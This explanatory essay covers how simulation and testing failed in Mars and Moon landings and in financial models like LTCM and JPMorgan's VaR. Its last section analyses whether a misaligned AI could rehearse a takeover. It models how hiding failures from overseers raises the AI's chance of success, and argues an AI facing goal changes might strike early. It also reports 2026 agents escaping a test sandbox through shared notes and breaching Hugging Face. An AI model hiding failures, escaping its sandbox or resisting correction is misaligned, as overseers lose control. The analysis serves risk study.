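NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) notes that the engineers knew the sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but that no test plan required anyone to check whether the software would ignore them. The engineers didn't repeat the full test of the legs after correcting a wiring fault, and they never tested the touchdown software with the lander set up as it would fly. More randomized runs would not have helped unless they included the false signal, but a single full test with correctly wired legs might have been enough to reveal the fault.

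Independent reviewers nearly caught the flaw. After NASA lost the lander's companion orbiter in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a false touchdown signal. They had no remaining concerns after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software. But they had checked only that description, and the software did not behave as its designers intended.

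JPL had asked the team to land on Mars for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, the previous lander, so the team saved money by using calculations instead of tests where it could. The review board listed 22 functions that the lander needed between opening its parachute and touching down. It found the checking inadequate for 5 of the 7 functions that engineers had verified by analysis, but for only 3 of the 13 that they had tested. This is a reason to look first at the functions verified by analysis, but it doesn't prove that analysis was to blame, since engineers tend to rely on it for whatever is hardest to test, and the board made its judgments knowing that the mission had failed.

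The team had also saved money by not having the lander transmit data during its descent, so the board had no flight data to confirm its explanation and could not rule out six others. Two small probes that travelled with the lander also disappeared. Their team had cancelled an impact test of a complete, powered probe, and the board could not choose between four possible causes. The missing data made both costly failures much less useful to later landing teams.

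### Schiaparelli's spinning capsule

The European Space Agency (ESA) received data from Schiaparelli, its test lander, which crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. The parachute opened normally at a height of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The capsule then rotated faster than expected. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* explains that the sensor measuring the rotation briefly reached the top of its range, which left the software with a badly wrong estimate of which way the capsule was pointing.

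The software calculated height from the distance measured by the radar:

height = distance × cos(tilt).

The cosine of any angle above 90 degrees is negative. For example, if the radar measured 4 kilometres and the software took the tilt to be 120 degrees, the software would calculate a height of −2 kilometres. Schiaparelli's software made this kind of mistake, behaved as if the capsule had landed and switched off the thrusters. The capsule hit the ground at about 150 metres per second, according to the BBC's *Schiaparelli*.

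Schiaparelli's simulator included the condition that caused the crash, but with the wrong values. According to Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks*, the first root cause listed by the inquiry was that the parachute model made the capsule's motion too gentle. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* adds that the randomized runs included no worst cases. Nobody expected the sensor to reach its limit, so nobody had firmly specified how the software should respond.

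One wrong value therefore hid a second fault, because none of the simulated capsules spun fast enough to create the conditions that the software handled badly. Fault injection could have exposed the problem even with the wrong parachute model, since an engineer can simply feed in a reading at the sensor's limit and see what happens. A check that the height was above zero might also have helped. The investigators thought Schiaparelli could still have landed safely with better checks like these.

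JPL also had better knowledge of the motion. It had paid close attention to how a capsule swings under its parachute when preparing Curiosity, whose fastest rotation was well within its limit of 120 degrees per second.

After the inquiry, ESA's director general, Jan Wörner, pointed out that if the sensor had not reached its limit and the landing had succeeded, the agency would probably not have found the other weaknesses (IFLScience, *Mars lander crashed because it thought it was underground*). More generally, a successful landing shows only that the lander's remaining faults did not cause a crash on that attempt.

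### Two crashes by one company

The Japanese company ispace has crashed two landers on the Moon, for different reasons. In April 2023, the first was following its planned descent when it passed over a crater's rim and the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres. The measured height jumped, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and from then on used only its own estimate of the height (ispace, 2023). When that estimate reached zero, the lander was descending at under a metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell, and a fall from 5 kilometres on the Moon ends at about 127 metres per second.

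The rule that rejected the reading was meant to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. It became dangerous because the company had changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately include the ground along the new route. They left out the cliff. Orbiting spacecraft had already mapped the Moon's surface in detail, so the engineers could have found the problem by rerunning the simulated landing with a map of the new route.

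ispace expanded its simulations for its second attempt, in June 2025, and the software worked. But the laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the ground, began giving valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact ended 193 metres above the surface, with the lander travelling at 42 metres per second.

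ispace (2025) found no fault in the software, the engines or the way the rangefinder was installed. It concluded that the instrument had probably either deteriorated on the journey or never performed as well as expected. In either case the engineers had included the rangefinder in their plans but relied on the wrong value for its performance. The company is expanding its tests and choosing its landing sensors again, which it expects to add up to 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions.

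The rangefinder on the first lander measured the cliff correctly, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129*. Jatan.space also reports that the manufacturer stopped making that model, so the second lander carried a different one. The engineers had learned from the first crash what was wrong with their software and that the old rangefinder worked, but the second lesson no longer helped them once they replaced the rangefinder.

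### What Chandrayaan-2 taught Chandrayaan-3

India's two attempts to land on the Moon show what a team can learn from one failure. Chandrayaan-2's lander crashed in September 2019. S. Somanath, who later headed India's space agency, ISRO, explained in 2023 that its engines had produced more thrust than expected. The resulting errors built up while the lander held a steady angle to take pictures for navigation. It then had to turn quickly to correct them, but its software limited how fast it could turn because the designers had not expected it to need to turn so fast. The lander was also aiming for an area only 500 metres square, which left it little freedom to land elsewhere.

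The simulator had included the engines, but with too narrow a range for their thrust, and the same assumption had influenced the limit on turning. As in the similar case of Schiaparelli, an optimistic value meant that the simulations did not cover the conditions in which the software would fail.

Besides correcting the thrust, ISRO's engineers went through the ways sensors, engines and calculations could go wrong, and tried to make the next lander survive them. They enlarged the target to 4 by 2.5 kilometres, 40 times the original area. They added fuel, strengthened the legs and fitted another sensor to measure speed. They also rehearsed more with real equipment, carrying the sensors on a helicopter and firing the engines while the lander hung from a crane. Chandrayaan-3 landed on 23 August 2023.

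A careful team could have made most of these changes without first losing a lander. It can add fuel and enlarge the target area without knowing what will go wrong, just as planners can add spare helicopters to a raid. But rehearsal had not shown ISRO that the ranges it tested were too narrow, and probably had not made it willing to build in wider margins. Chandrayaan-2 also left a working orbiter around the Moon, and its camera helped the engineers choose a safer site. Because ISRO made several changes at once and has landed only once, nobody can tell which of them Chandrayaan-3 needed.

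### Why first attempts are hard to count

Firefly Aerospace, an American company, landed Blue Ghost upright on the Moon in March 2025 on its first attempt (Engadget, *Firefly's Blue Ghost lander successfully touched down on the moon*). Blue Ghost was one of four missions that had flown by late 2026 under a NASA programme that pays companies to deliver cargo to the Moon, and *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) describes it as the only complete success. Two landers from another company toppled over on landing, and the fourth spacecraft had engine trouble soon after launch and never attempted a landing.

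So far, 2026 has added little to this record. By 26 October, none of the four American landers that NASA had hoped would launch under the programme that year had done so. In August, China called off the launch of its Chang'e-7 lander hours before liftoff and postponed it to 2027 at the earliest.

One success in four would be a very uncertain estimate even if the missions were independent, and they weren't. The two landers that toppled came from the same company, and the second attempt drew on the first. It also isn't always clear what counts as a first attempt. Curiosity was the first rover to land by sky crane, but it was the seventh spacecraft to land successfully on Mars, and its team knew how the others had behaved.

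Failures also change the odds for other missions. When Mars Polar Lander disappeared, NASA was already building a similar lander for 2001. The review board gave that project a long list of faults to fix, including the false touchdown signal and several unrelated to the probable cause of the crash. NASA cancelled the 2001 landing but later rebuilt the spacecraft as Phoenix, which landed on Mars at its first attempt in 2008. A tally would show one failure and one success, but not that the engineers who prepared Phoenix could learn from the earlier failure.

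## Financial models that passed their own tests

A trading firm can compare its models with real prices every day, while landing teams may wait years for a single result. Banks also employ people to check models before anyone relies on them. Even so, some of the models behind the best-known losses in finance had passed their checks.

### How a model passes

A trading model chooses what to buy and sell, while a risk model estimates how much a portfolio could lose. A common measure of risk is *value at risk* (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR is £10 million at 99 per cent confidence, the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred.

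Analysts first fit the model's parameters to past prices. In a *backtest*, they run the model over a past period and compare its forecasts or profits with what happened. In a *stress test*, they calculate what the portfolio would lose in a particular disaster, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash, without estimating how likely the disaster is. Finally, someone who did not build the model and gains nothing from its approval reviews the theory, data and tests.

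A year of backtesting can easily miss a moderately bad risk model. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 99 per cent VaR on two or three days, and under international banking rules up to four such days has long counted as a good result. If losses exceed the VaR twice as often as they should, and the days are independent, there is still a 44 per cent chance of four or fewer such days in a year.

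### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Traders often judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the return. Suppose a researcher backtests 1,000 independent strategies on ten years of prices, and none of them has any real value. Their annual Sharpe ratios will scatter around zero with a standard error of about 1/√T for T years of data, or 0.32 for ten years. On average, the best of the 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard errors above zero.

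The winner will therefore have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0, which many fund managers would be glad to achieve. If the researcher had tested only that strategy, the chance of a result this good by luck would have been less than one in a thousand. Testing a million worthless strategies would raise the expected best result to about 4.9 standard errors.

In 2014, Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction called the *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which compares the winning strategy's result with the best result expected from the same number of worthless strategies. For example, a ratio of 1.3 over ten years is 4.1 standard errors above zero, but only about 0.9 standard errors above the 1.0 expected from luck, well short of the 1.6 that a conventional test requires. The full formula also allows for occasional extreme losses, which make a Sharpe ratio less reliable.

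The correction depends on an accurate count of the strategies tested. A researcher may forget strategies they abandoned early, or may not know how many a colleague tried on the same price data. Near-copies of a strategy also add less to the search than independent ones, so the researcher has to estimate how many independent strategies they effectively tested.

Selection also misleads people who are choosing among good options. Smith and Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose three projects are equally valuable, and a company estimates the value of each with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is £1 million. If it picks the project with the highest estimate, that project will on average be worth about £0.85 million less than estimated. Each estimate was unbiased before selection, but the highest is probably too high. The optimizer's curse is therefore a form of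 model exploitation that random noise alone can cause.

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average result of similar options. If true Sharpe ratios in some market vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the backtest has a standard error of 0.32, the researcher should keep only 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.32²), or about 28 per cent, of the observed ratio. A backtested ratio of 1.3 becomes about 0.4. This correction is difficult to make for an unprecedented plan, because there are few similar options from which to estimate the average.

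*Out-of-sample testing* avoids much of this arithmetic. The researcher hides part of the data, chooses a strategy using the rest, then tests that strategy once on the hidden part. If the strategy is worthless, its expected result on the hidden data is zero, however many others it outperformed earlier. But if the researcher responds to a bad result by testing another strategy on the same hidden data, those data are now helping to choose the strategy, and a worthless one may eventually pass by luck.

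The same bias affects estimates of risk. *Assessing the Risk in Sample Minimum Risk Portfolios* (Basak, Jagannathan and Ma, 2004) shows that a portfolio chosen to have the lowest estimated risk will on average be riskier than estimated, because the optimizer puts the most money into combinations of assets that happened to offset one another in the sample. With 100 assets and 250 days of independent, normally distributed returns, the estimated volatility is only about 60 per cent of the true figure.

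### Long-Term Capital Management

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, finds this mistake in the failure of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included leading financial economists. The fund used the same estimates of how assets move together to choose its positions and to measure their risk, and it based those estimates on a short stretch of recent history.

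Many of LTCM's positions were *convergence trades*. If two similar bonds have slightly different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and *short* the more expensive one, which means borrowing and selling it. The trader profits if the prices converge, whether bonds in general rise or fall. The profit on each pair is small, so the fund borrowed heavily to hold many pairs.

This worked very well for several years. According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and other American agencies, the fund returned about 40 per cent in both 1995 and 1996 and almost 20 per cent in 1997. At the end of 1997 it gave $2.7 billion back to investors, leaving $4.8 billion in capital, but apparently did not reduce its positions. By the following August it had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times that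 capital. It also held futures, swaps and other contracts on underlying amounts of more than $1.4 trillion, although many of these would have partly offset one another.

LTCM maintained that all this was about as risky as owning American shares without borrowing. That could be true only if losses in one market usually came with gains or small changes elsewhere. Suppose a fund holds 100 equal positions, each with standard deviation s, and every pair has correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the average result is

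s × √[(1 + 99ρ) / 100].

Suppose a fund holds 100 equal positions, and the return on each has a standard deviation of s. The standard deviation of the fund's return is 0.1s if the positions are uncorrelated, but 0.55s if every pair has a correlation of 0.3. If the fund's model assumed no correlation and the actual correlation is 0.3, the fund is more than five times as risky as its model estimated, although no single position has become riskier.

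On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and announced it would stop paying some of its debts. Frightened investors around the world sold assets that seemed risky or hard to trade. LTCM had spread its money across many countries, but most of its trades were the same bet, that the extra return investors demanded for holding such assets would shrink. Instead, that extra return grew almost everywhere at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, which was less than 1.5 per cent of its assets but 44 per cent of the capital it had at the start of the month.

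With $2.3 billion left, the fund would have had to sell more than half its assets to get back to a leverage ratio of 25 to 1. It couldn't do so without moving prices against itself, partly because some of its futures positions made up more than a tenth of all open contracts in their market. Its lenders also demanded more collateral, and many tried to value its positions at what they would fetch in a forced sale. On 23 September, 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund.

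The CFTC report concludes that LTCM's models underestimated both the risk and the effect of the fund's own positions on markets. A backtest would not have revealed that effect, because it would have used prices from a time when LTCM was smaller or did not exist. A stress test could have revealed it, but only if someone had thought to assume that every market would move against the fund while buyers disappeared.

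### The quantitative funds in August 2007

LTCM was one very large fund, but the trouble in August 2007 came from many smaller funds that had independently built similar portfolios. They used statistical models to buy shares that looked cheap or promising and short an equal value of shares that did not. A general rise or fall in the stock market was supposed to have little effect on them.

During the week of 6 August, several of these funds suffered unprecedented losses, although the market as a whole moved fairly little. Khandani and Lo, in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, quote David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, one such loss would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-138, so it is much better evidence that the model was wrong than that the bank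 was unlucky.

Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' records, so they simulated simple strategies of the same kind. One strategy, without borrowing, lost about 7 per cent over three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. It had earned more than 1 per cent a day in 1995, before trading costs, but less than 0.2 per cent by 2007. As competition increased, funds that wanted to keep their returns up had a reason to borrow more.

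A fund that borrows to keep its assets at eight times its capital must sell 7 per cent of its assets whenever they lose 1 per cent of their value. If many such funds hold the same shares and their sales push the price down by another 0.5 per cent, they have to sell again, which lowers the price by a further 0.25 per cent, and so on until the total fall reaches 2 per cent. If each round of selling instead lowers the price by as much as the fall that caused it, the selling continues until somebody else buys or the funds run out of shares.

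In the published version of their paper, Khandani and Lo found signs that funds had been reducing such positions throughout July. They identified a burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 pm. From 8 August, some of the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell seem to have withdrawn. This explanation is an inference from prices, but it fits the quick recovery better than the idea that all those shares had suddenly become worse investments.

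A fund could have tested its own strategy perfectly and still missed this, because its simulator would have needed data on its competitors' holdings and debts, which they kept secret.

### Mortgages and a spreadsheet

A larger error in the same years concerned correlation. Banks combined thousands of American mortgages into pools and sold claims on the payments. Holders of the safest claims lost money only after the other holders had absorbed losses, so the safety of these claims depended on how many borrowers would default together.

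Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the safest claims lose money only if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 4 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that house prices fall and 32 per cent of borrowers default, and that otherwise 2 per cent default. The average default rate is still 5 per cent, so someone who checked only the average would not see the difference, but the safest claims now lose money about one time in ten.

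The models' users had estimated correlations mostly from years in which American house prices were rising. Their confidence in the models also contributed to the models' failure, because it made mortgages easier to sell for pooling. Lenders who could easily sell their mortgages had less reason to care whether borrowers could repay, and they lent to many who couldn't. Easy credit helped push up house prices, which kept defaults low for a while and made the models look right.

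In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase approved a new value-at-risk (VaR) model for an investment office that was exceeding its risk limits, and the office's reported risk fell by roughly half. The bank first reported the office's average VaR for the first quarter of 2012 as $67 million, then corrected it to $129 million after returning to the old model. The office eventually lost more than $6 billion on its credit derivatives.

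The bank's own inquiry found that staff ran the new model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 1.0 to 1.2, that formula gives a change of 9 per cent instead of 18. The inquiry also found some evidence that reviewers had hurried because the office wanted its model approved. More careful validation could have caught the error and shown sooner how risky the trades were, although the spreadsheet did not cause them. This case therefore supports doing the checks properly, but in August 2007 proper checks would probably not have been enough.

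### When people learn of the plan

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why models of people fail when somebody acts on them. People base their decisions partly on what they expect governments and others to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

Suppose unemployment depends only on inflation that people did not expect:

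unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

In a hypothetical economy, people have expected 2 per cent inflation for years, and the actual rate has varied around that. An economist who compares inflation with unemployment correctly finds that each extra point of inflation has gone with half a point less unemployment. The government then raises inflation from 2 to 5 per cent, hoping to cut unemployment from 5 to 3.5 per cent. Once people expect 5 per cent inflation, unemployment goes back to 5 per cent. The economist's model could have passed every out-of-sample test, because expectations were the same in all the data.

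If a simulator predicts people's behaviour only from their past behaviour, success on old records shows only that it works while they are unaware of the plan or indifferent to it. To predict what they will do once they know about the plan, the simulator needs a model of what they want and what they will infer. Lucas recommended building economic models on people's aims and constraints for this reason, but economists still disagree about how well such models predict. A planner can also look for a plan that works even if everyone knows about it, such as an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game.

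Investment research gives a rough measure of how much publicity matters. McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 characteristics of companies that academics had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26 per cent lower after the original data ended but before publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. The 26 per cent drop is an upper limit on how much selection had inflated the original results, since some traders may have learned of a finding early. The further drop probably came mostly from investors who had read the research. On average, more than 40 per cent of the original return survived, so a plan can still work, though less well, after others react to it.

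### What supervisors expect

For 15 years the main American guide to good practice was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with the independence and influence to get a model changed. Banks were to compare forecasts with actual results from a period not used to build the model, and to review each model at least once a year. The guidance also warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in quiet times, when the data contain few bad days.

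The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge, out-of-sample tests and comparison with real results, but lets each bank decide how often to conduct reviews. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, confirms that examiners will not criticize a bank simply for departing from the guidance. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

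The April guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. On 4 November the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners that does, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's warning that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with prompts or updates.

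These rules address JPMorgan's kind of error better than the problem of August 2007. Under the 2026 guidance, banks are supposed to look for assumptions that several of their own models share, but a reviewer at one bank can't see what its competitors hold. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by the US General Accounting Office, found that regulators had likewise examined individual firms and markets but neglected the links between them.

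*Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) describes the concern that when markets become more volatile, many banks exceed their value-at-risk (VaR) limits at the same time and have to sell into falling prices. A rule that protects one bank could then make the simulator less accurate for all of them.

### Why many models keep working

These disasters are a biased sample, because models that fail are more likely to be written about than models that work. Many trading and lending models stay useful for years. The market-making strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated lost heavily in the week of 6 August but was profitable before and after that week. A trader who had used it with little borrowed money would probably have survived.

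Fast feedback is a large part of the explanation. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is S, it takes about 4/S² years for its average profit to be two standard errors above zero. That is four years for a ratio of 1 and about 16 trading days for a ratio of 8, which a firm making thousands of small trades a day may achieve. Such a firm can soon tell when its model has stopped working, and correct it or switch it off. Valuing positions at current prices every day also makes losses hard to hide. LTCM did this too, and its managers knew about the trouble well before the money ran out, but their positions were already too large to sell.

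Limited size is therefore as important as feedback. According to the CFTC report, most of the hedge funds that filed reports held assets worth less than twice their capital. Such a fund can lose 10 per cent on its assets and still have at least 80 per cent of its capital. A 4 per cent loss wipes out a fund with assets worth 25 times its capital.

The successful models depend on continual real-world trial and error, with each trial small enough that a failure is survivable. Their record supports using simulation to reduce the number and cost of real attempts, but it provides little evidence about a plan that someone can carry out only once and at full size. Traders often test a new strategy with a small amount of money before committing more. That exposes mistakes in the data and software but, like the supermarket chain's purchase of a single shop, reveals little about how others would react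 to a much larger deal.

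## Whether an AI could rehearse its way past visible failure

A trading firm can survive failures by keeping them small. A *misaligned* AI system, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might not have that option if it tried to take power from people, because they could switch it off after the first failed attempt. Some people think a capable enough system would rehearse in simulation until it could succeed the first time. Others expect it to need so much real-world trial and error that people would have years to notice.

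In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the best-known argument that an AI could succeed without practice. In the scenario that *Contra EY* quotes, an AI designs a new technology by computation alone, gets people to make the first parts without knowing their purpose, and uses the result before anyone can respond. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because a real system could probably think of something better. He also argues that a strong reasoner could learn much more than people do from the same evidence. The answer to a yes-or-no question can rule out half of the equally likely explanations, so twenty well-chosen questions could identify one explanation in a million.

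Yudkowsky thinks people will have to make a dangerously capable AI safe on the first try, and will probably fail because they can't learn from a mistake that kills them. He can consistently expect the AI to succeed at its own first attempt, provided that it is a much better planner than people are. But the phrase "sufficiently capable" doesn't specify how much better it has to be. A system that could foresee everything relevant would succeed by definition. It matters more whether less capable systems will try first and fail.

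### Decades of work through human hands

Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* bases its objection on the history of technology. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but by then engineers had four decades of experience with aeroplanes. The Wright brothers took 4 years to build their first successful one, and by Sokolsky's count mass production took another 23. He gives 36 years for messenger RNA vaccines, from the first synthesis to mass production. He concludes that an AI would also need about 30 years for any technology that new, because people would have to carry out its experiments. It would also depend on them for electricity and spare parts, since making even a pencil requires loggers, miners, railways and power stations.

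These intervals probably overstate how long the necessary experiments take. Commenters point out that few people worked on submarines for much of the 63 years between an early prototype and the first sinking of a warship. About 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, well before Sokolsky's date for mass production. Some delays came from a lack of money, demand or suitable materials, which an AI might not face.

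Sokolsky's point about factories is harder to answer. According to a comment he quotes, even highly automated factories need people to supply materials, adjust machines and finish products. A computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make, even in a plant already equipped for it. An AI could design a faster plant, but someone would still have to build it.

Some commenters reply that an AI could gain power without new technology, by manipulating people or breaking into computers. Sokolsky asks how, without trial and error, it would become confident that it could do this. One answer is that it could practise small deceptions online, since a failed one would have almost no consequences for it. This would still be real-world trial and error, but it would be hidden, because people could mistake the attempts for ordinary spam or fraud.

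### Skills that are hard to practise in private

Reed doubts that an AI could acquire the necessary skills inside a data centre. Most of the text available for training describes tasks instead of recording how somebody did them, as if a chess program had to learn from commentary without seeing any games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Simulated practice also needs a way to score the results, and the score may be wrong. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI that used such scores to improve itself might get better at passing tests without getting much better at the work.

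Perhaps an AI could privately develop a very good learning method, then use it to pick up the missing skills quickly once it was acting in the real world. Reed answers that without real problems, the AI couldn't tell which learning method was best. This is less convincing than the rest of his argument, because robots trained in varied simulations have learned to adapt to some conditions that their designers never simulated.

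Reed's argument also concerns skill in nearly every field, whereas a plan to take power might need only a few skills. He accepts that software is an exception, and he expects AI companies to collect the missing data by deploying their systems throughout the economy. If he is right, a sudden takeover by an AI that has never been used outside its data centre is unlikely. But a widely used system would get much of its practice from its ordinary work.

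### Plans with many steps

A takeover plan might require persuading a stranger, building a device nobody has built before, and predicting how governments will respond. The AI could avoid real-world trials only if it could compute the result of every step accurately enough in the time available. If even one step needs real-world trials, the plan takes longer and people have more chances to discover it.

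An AI's developers might notice the rehearsal itself. If the AI secretly used half of its computing power to simulate a plan, it would do its assigned work more slowly. The developers might investigate, or replace it with a faster system before it was ready to carry out the plan.

Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. If the steps are independent, the whole plan works with probability 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. For the whole plan to have a 99 per cent chance, each step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

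The steps may not be independent. If all five depend on the same assumption, they may succeed or fail together, and the plan then has a 90 per cent chance of working. If no two steps ever fail together, the chance is 50 per cent. An error that affects several steps can therefore be less harmful than separate errors, although it also makes backups less useful.

Recovering from failures also helps. If the AI can repeat any failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 95 per cent. If it can retry only half of the failures, the plan works about 75 per cent of the time.

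The probability given to each step of a plan should assume that the earlier steps worked. Otherwise a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps, since twenty steps at 90 per cent each give only a 12 per cent chance of success. A system that has completed nineteen difficult steps is probably good at the twentieth. A planner can also choose steps whose results are easy to predict, or that other people have already tested and published. The objection that the risks of many steps add up is therefore strongest against a plan that can't avoid something new, and it doesn't rule out every plan.

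### Getting more from each experiment

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare research by a fast-thinking AI to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which is only two and a half times faster overall. In the same way, if a project takes two years of thinking and one of experiments, even instant thinking leaves a year of experiments.

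Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to shorten the remaining year too. It could look for a quicker test, answer several questions with one complicated experiment, or run many unreliable tests at once. If 15 independent tests are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 95 per cent of the time. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment.

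This is a good reason to doubt Sokolsky's figure of 30 years, but some of the methods that save time also make the work easier to notice. If each of the 15 tests has a 2 per cent chance of attracting attention, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one will. The genome researchers worked openly, with public money and many laboratories, so a secret project couldn't use all the same shortcuts.

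A planner can also prepare for several answers instead of finding out which is right. Engineers built the GPS satellites to keep time with or without a correction for relativity. This approach works if the right answer is among those the planner has thought of and one device can allow for all of them.

Commenters on *Contra EY* disagree about how far thinking could replace experiments in engineering. One observes that after a software failure, engineers can nearly always see how they could have predicted it. But they can't build large programs without many failures, partly because they don't know in advance which of thousands of details will matter. A better reasoner could check more of those details.

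More careful thought might also have prevented the false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander and the surprise of the dust on Eagle Claw, because people on both projects already had the relevant facts. But it wouldn't have revealed that the prisoners had left Son Tay before the raid.

### Success before notice

An AI doesn't need to succeed the first time if people miss its early failures. Suppose the movers succeed with probability p each time they try to get the sofa upstairs, and the caretaker notices each failure with probability d. They stop if he notices, and otherwise try again. Each attempt therefore ends in success with probability p, in a noticed failure with probability (1 − p)d, or in an unnoticed failure that leads to another try. Unnoticed failures only postpone the result, so the chance of success before notice is

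p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If the caretaker notices 30 per cent of failures, a rehearsal that raises p from 20 to 50 per cent raises the movers' chance from 45 to 77 per cent. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Success per try | 10% of failures noticed | 30% noticed | 50% noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 71% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 91% | 77% | 67% | 50% |
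| 90% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Rehearsal can therefore make a large difference even if it is far from perfect, and so can better concealment. If each try has a 20 per cent chance of success, reducing the share of failures that the caretaker notices from 30 to 7.5 per cent also raises the movers' overall chance of success from 45 to 77 per cent.

The last column shows that even if people notice every failed attempt, the AI's chance of success is still p, because the first attempt may work. Against a system with a 90 per cent chance per try, they would have to prevent the attempt or detect the preparations for it.

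The formula assumes that p and d stay the same, but the planner may learn from an unnoticed failure. If the first one raises p from 20 to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises from 45 to 63 per cent. A failure can also make observers more alert without revealing the plan. If it raises d from 30 to 80 per cent while p stays at 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 33 per cent. Some failures make a second try impossible, such as one that destroys the only available equipment.

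The formula also covers only one planner. If there are many misaligned systems, the most overconfident will tend to act first. Suppose a takeover needs ten years of preparation, and each system's estimate of that time is independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of two years. Among 1,000 systems, the lowest estimate will average about 3.5 years, so the first attempt will probably come much too early and fail. Among three systems, the lowest will average 8.3 years. Copies of the same AI may make the same mistake, so a thousand copies could behave more like one system than a thousand independent ones.

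An AI may act early even if it knows it isn't ready. One commenter argues that if an AI expects its developers to change its goals, it may choose a plan that will probably fail because waiting means certain defeat. Acting early makes visible failures more likely, but they would protect people only if people understood them and responded in time.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on how quickly people notice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to solve the test.

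The agents reached the internet through real trial and error. On 8 May an agent tried to reach it through an internal service and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, helped by notes that agents had left for one another. OpenAI blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents found another route within two days. Some of these agents had trained during the weeks when the notes and the internet access were available.

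The table shows what OpenAI's staff noticed and how they responded.

| 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the shared notes, and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to a hacking test | The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the internal service | Staff took it offline and blocked the known routes |
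| 19 July | More suspicious activity | Staff connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th, and OpenAI announced it on the 21st |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the earlier signs. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it didn't recognise the wider implications when it opened a security investigation on 5 July.

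In the formula, noticing a failure ends the attempts, but here it didn't. If people act on only half of the failures they notice, an observer who notices 30 per cent of failures stops the planner no more often than one who notices 15 per cent and always acts. If each try has a 20 per cent chance of success, this raises the planner's overall chance of success from 45 to about 63 per cent.

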